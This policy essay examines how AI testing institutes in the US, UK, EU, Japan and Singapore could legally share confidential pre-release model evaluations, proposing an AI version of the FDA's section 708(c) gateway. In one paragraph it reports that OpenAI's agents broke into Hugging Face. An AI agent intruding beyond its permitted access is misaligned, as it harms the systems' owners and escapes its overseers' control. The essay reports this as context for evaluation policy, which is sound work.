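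The testers also had to trust the companies that supplied the enclave. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave is secure as long as the cloud provider and the chipmaker don't collude. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so a tester worried about Google had to rely on the chipmakers' independence and on the software having no serious flaws. For a test between governments, the institutes could reduce this risk by renting the computer from a company with no interest in the model. They might still worry about the most capable states, which may be able to infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

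B would also want to know that the model in the enclave was the one the developer later released. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes publishing signed test results in a public register, so that users can check whether they are using the model that passed. Without something like this, a developer could send a well-behaved version for testing and sell a different one.

Enclaves are least helpful when B doesn't yet know what to ask. In the pilot, the testers prepared questions in advance and received overall scores, but an expert looking for weaknesses reads each answer before choosing the next question. The three institutes that disagreed about the maths problems would have struggled to find their mistake from scores alone. An enclave could also release the transcripts, but somebody would then have to protect them.

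### When the answers are dangerous

The answers can be dangerous even when the questions are hidden. If B switches off the safeguards and asks for help with a biological weapon, a good answer is hazardous wherever it is stored. B may still have to keep it so that an expert can judge whether the instructions would work.

B could have a second AI model grade the answers inside the enclave and release only the grades. This would work well for questions with a clear right answer. It would be less reliable for a long laboratory procedure, where the grading model might miss a single wrong step that can make the whole procedure useless.

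Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting dangerous details that aren't essential to the findings, and giving the most sensitive reports only to testers with strong security. Alternatively, under an arrangement like the FDA's rule for visiting scientists, B's experts could read the answers at A's offices and go home with their conclusions, while A kept the transcripts. The experts would remember some of what they had read, but a general conclusion is much safer to send abroad than a complete set of instructions.

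This would work only if A could admit foreign experts. The US institute's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments. That should keep dangerous answers secure, but it would probably also exclude most foreign experts.

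## Would these devices work for AI institutes?

Most AI institutes have no legal provision comparable to the one that allows the FDA to send confidential files abroad. They test models because developers let them, and they hold the developers' secrets mainly under agreements. The EU's AI Office is the main exception, because it can demand information and has its own rule on sharing it with other countries.

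### What the institutes may do today

The American institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a research unit of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Its staff, like other federal employees, are subject to the Trade Secrets Act. There appears to be no equivalent of section 708(c) that would let CAISSI share a developer's secrets abroad, so it would need the developer's consent or some other legal authority. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved a bill to put the centre into law, but that would not necessarily give it the power to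 share confidential information.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of a government department and has no statutory power to demand a model. Its agreements and the ordinary law of confidence protect what developers tell it, and it can share this abroad if they consent. Information from a foreign government has stronger protection, because a British official who makes a damaging disclosure of confidential information obtained from another state commits a crime under section 3 of the Official Secrets Act 1989. AISI could therefore give CAISSI a fairly convincing assurance that it would keep CAISSI's reports confidential.

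The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. But most of a developer's duties begin when it puts a model on the EU market, so the Office would probably struggle to make a developer show it an unreleased one.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code. It also contains a statutory gateway that lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them that guarantees adequate protection. CAISI and AISI can't license a model or fine its developer, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that neither is a regulatory authority. The only institute with a gateway written for AI might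 then be unable to use it to exchange information with the two institutes that see the most unreleased models.

Japan's institute is part of a public agency that promotes information technology, and Singapore's is based at a university. Neither can compel a developer to hand over a model. Under Japan's 2025 AI law, companies are expected to cooperate with the government but face no penalty if they don't.

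| Institute | Can it compel information? | What mainly protects developers' secrets? | May it share them abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (CAISSI) | No | The Trade Secrets Act and its agreements | With consent or other legal authority |
| UK (AISI) | No | Its agreements and the law of confidence | With consent |
| EU (AI Office) | Yes, mostly for models on the EU market | Article 78 of the AI Act | Yes, with regulatory authorities under a confidentiality arrangement |
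| Japan | No | Probably its agreements | Probably only with consent |
| Singapore | No | Probably its agreements | Probably only with consent |

All five belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It took that name in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator, and was previously the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) listed the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

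The 2024 mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes only sets out plans, so it wouldn't authorise CAISI to disclose anything that the Trade Secrets Act protects. The network's new name also suggests that its members compare measurement methods, which they can mostly do without exchanging a developer's secrets.

### The argument for borrowing the devices

The argument for applying the regulators' methods to AI goes roughly as follows:

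1. AI institutes hold the same kind of secrets as other regulators.
2. The same kind of legal bar stops them from sharing these secrets.
3. The regulators' devices lift that bar for a recipient they have checked and for a limited use.
4. AI institutes can meet the conditions attached to the devices.
5. The devices would therefore let them share.

AI developers' secrets are mostly of the same kind as drug companies'. Both fear that a rival will learn their methods or unpublished results. But an AI leak can also endanger people who have nothing to do with the developer. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that the techniques testers use to draw out a model's dangerous abilities could help someone misuse it. Even bare results could show a hostile group which kinds of research are promising. Even if a developer waives its commercial interest in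 secrecy, the public still has an interest in keeping attack methods away from criminals.

The legal barriers are less alike. The FDA needed an Act of Congress because a statute prohibited it from sharing manufacturing secrets. In Britain, Japan and Singapore, the barrier is usually the institute's own promise to the developer, which the developer can waive in writing. That makes sharing easier if the developer is willing, but if it isn't, a memorandum between two institutes won't help, because neither can release the other from its promise to the developer.

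These devices are meant for cases where the law or the information's owner prevents sharing. In September, the White House created a different obstacle by asking developers to keep new models from AISI, a request since reversed. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that the US government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A waiver from Anthropic would not have removed either obstacle.

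Some institutes could meet the conditions more easily than others. AISI can point to a criminal statute and several years of testing unreleased models. CAISSI would have more trouble reassuring a foreign partner about who could read a shared report next year. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), officials recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. One director was hired and fired within days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. CAISSI is still working, and on 24 November it asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

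Other American officials might also see the report. Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISSI's tests and give it feedback through an interagency task force, as NIST announced in May. Congress could also demand files. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs' promises to investigate AI companies. A foreign partner would need a commitment from CAISSI that covered both other agencies and Congress, even if CAISSI could promise only to warn the partner of a demand from Congress.

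### Objections and replies

Many AI institutes aren't regulators. The FDA's rule on commercial information lets it share only with officials who do a job like its own, so an institute with no power over developers may seem not to qualify under a similar rule. But an AI rule could define the job as testing models for a government. Drug law already does something similar by letting the FDA share files with the World Health Organization, which doesn't license medicines in the United States.

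The institutes' other jobs are a bigger problem. CAISSI also assesses international competition in AI, and its duties include helping "to ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. A French developer could reasonably ask whether a report on its model would go to the people doing that work. A strict limit on how CAISSI could use the report might reassure the developer, but calling CAISSI a regulator wouldn't.

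Another objection is that developers can stop cooperating. Thurnherr worries that an institute that shares too widely will lose developers' trust, and that an institute without legal powers may not know what to ask for. One reply is that parallel scientific advice and the joint reactor reviews also depend on the company's consent, and both have lasted for years. However, drug and reactor companies eventually need a licence, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

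Public and political pressure may partly replace the licence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. OpenAI has since agreed to give four private evaluators "deep access", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, they may see source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training. That is more than most AI institutes could legally demand. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and developers can limit or end such access. The agreements show that a developer under pressure will open its files to outsiders, but they don't show that it would let a government institute pass those files to another government.

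Governments may also want to keep a powerful model's abilities to themselves. If American officials learn that a model can find flaws in widely used software, they may want to fix their own systems before telling anyone else, and some may want to use the flaws against other countries. A confidentiality commitment doesn't remove either motive. The best reason to share anyway is that the other country often has something to offer in return. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, so it could gain a lot from British testing. That helps to explain why the United States might share with Britain, but it gives the United States little reason to share with Kenya, which has fewer results to trade.

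Finally, models may change faster than agencies can exchange letters. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, the same day that OpenAI introduced two new models, as ITPro reported. But setting up an arrangement usually takes longer than using it, as the FDA and the EMA found. AI institutes could check each other and sign their commitments before a particular model exists. They could then send a short finding at once and the full report later. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly recommends putting speed and usefulness ahead of completeness in AI information sharing generally.

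### What others have proposed

Thurnherr's paper is the most detailed published proposal on what the British and American institutes should share with the network. Under this proposal, an institute should share information by default unless it includes sensitive proprietary information or could, if leaked, advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. For now, an institute should not share information of either kind with the network, though it might still share it with a trusted ally. The institute should decide unclear cases individually.

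| Decision | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Detailed testing methods, forecasts of what models will be able to do, pre-release results shared after release |
| Withhold from the network | Pre-release results shared before release, access to unreleased models, weights, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

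Under this scheme, the same test report moves from "withhold" to "case by case" on the day the developer releases the model, so Institute A could answer the first request more safely by waiting until then. But B may want the report to prepare for the release, and a warning about a cyberattack tool is worth much less once people are using it.

The scheme mainly helps an institute decide whether sharing is wise. It doesn't establish whether sharing is legal, so CAISSI could judge a report suitable for a trusted ally and still lack the authority to send it. Thurnherr also acknowledges that the categories are broad and will need revision, for example if institutes gain the power to compel information. The category "evaluation results" covers both a report that gives one overall score and a report that explains how to obtain dangerous answers, although the two need very different protection.

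*AI Security Priorities* focuses more on how to run the system than on which documents to share. It recommends stating in advance which information is in scope, dividing recipients into access tiers, and enforcing limits on use. It also suggests tying reporting requirements to the benefits of access. For AI institutes, this could mean that members who never contributed their own results would stop receiving other members' results. The rule would discourage free riding, but it should make allowances for institutes that cannot get access from any developer.

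#### American action since the summer

American policy has so far focused on what developers tell their own government or auditors. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers may let the government test certain models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), this access is subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, among others. Developers may also work with the government to choose the trusted partners. If they chose a foreign institute, the framework could give it early access without any new law on trade secrets.

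The incidents of that summer led to further steps. On 9 October President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that they agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year. A developer could let an auditor send the same report to several institutes, so the institutes would not have to pass it to one another.

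The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would go further. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would normally have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers could no longer refuse to have those models tested, but the results would be held by an intelligence agency, which may be less willing than a civilian institute to share them abroad. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before new members take office in January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

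### A gateway modelled on section 708(c)

As an illustration, the table below rewrites the conditions of section 708(c) for AI. No legislature has considered this text. As before, A is the institute that holds the information and B is the foreign institute that wants it.

| Section 708(c) for drugs | Illustrative version for AI |
|---|---|
| The Commissioner certifies that the foreign government has the authority and demonstrated ability to protect trade secrets. | The head of A certifies B by name, after lawyers have checked its secrecy law and outside experts have tested its computer security. The certificate expires after two years. |
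| The recipient promises in writing to protect the information until the sponsor permits disclosure or the health secretary declares a relevant emergency. | B promises in writing to protect the information until the developer permits disclosure, and to report any suspected leak within one day. There is no emergency exception. |
| The FDA may share inspection information that the recipient could obtain itself, for civil regulatory purposes only. | *Routine case:* A may share its test report and transcripts if the developer has agreed in writing or has already given B access to the same model. Technical documents always require written agreement. B may use them only to evaluate the safety and security of AI models. |
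| The FDA may share other trade secrets to investigate or warn about a drug that has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. | *Warning case:* Without the developer's agreement, A may tell B what it needs to investigate or prepare for a serious danger from the model. |
| The written agreement governs onward sharing. | B may pass the information to another body, including its own country's intelligence agencies, only if A and the developer agree in writing. |
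| The FDA may share but doesn't have to. | The same. |

The warning case is the hardest to draft. Dangerous drugs are the exception, but almost any advanced AI model could give a hacker some help. If that were enough, A could treat every test result as a warning and ignore the developer's wishes. The law could instead limit warnings to cases where there are reasonable grounds to believe that the model gives substantially more help with a cyberattack, or with a biological or chemical weapon, than publicly available models do. CAISSI already concentrates on these dangers. A would still have to decide, probably quickly, what counts as "substantially" more help.

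The warning case would also override A's promise of secrecy to the developer. A should therefore write the warning case into the testing agreement, so that the developer knows about it before handing over the model. Some developers might refuse to be tested on those terms. That is a real drawback, but without the warning case, a developer could stop A from telling another country about an imminent danger.

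Such a gateway would not override export controls or rules on classified information. A might have to use a separate channel to send results from tests done in a classified setting. A would also need protection from freedom-of-information requests for anything B sent in return.

### The three requests under the gateway

Suppose CAISSI tests an American developer's unreleased model and finds that it can break into a common type of hospital software far more reliably than any model on the market. CAISSI has already certified AISI. The developer has agreed in writing to share the test report but nothing else, and hasn't given AISI access to the model.

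CAISSI could send the test report the same day. If the developer had refused consent, CAISSI could still use the warning case to tell AISI which software was at risk and how reliable the attack was, so that British hospitals could prepare. It would have to leave out the model's scores on unrelated tests, which AISI wouldn't need for this purpose. AISI would need permission from both CAISSI and the developer before it told the hospitals anything. To prepare for this, CAISSI should get the developer to approve a short text for the hospitals when it sends the warning, or the law should let AISI warn them in general terms.

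The **transcripts** don't meet the conditions of the routine case, because the developer hasn't agreed to share them or given AISI access. CAISI could send extracts under the warning case, so that AISI could check that the attack was real. CAISI would have little reason to send a complete set of working instructions, which would be dangerous if stolen. It wouldn't share the **technical documents** unless the developer agreed. To protect a hospital from the model, AISI would rarely need to know how the developer trained it.

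The gateway would not give AISI access to the unreleased model, so AISI would have to ask the developer for its own login. CAISSI could make this easier by adding a clause to its testing agreements under which developers offer access to certified institutes. But if the White House repeated its September request and the developer complied, AISI would have CAISSI's report but could not repeat the tests until the developer released the model.
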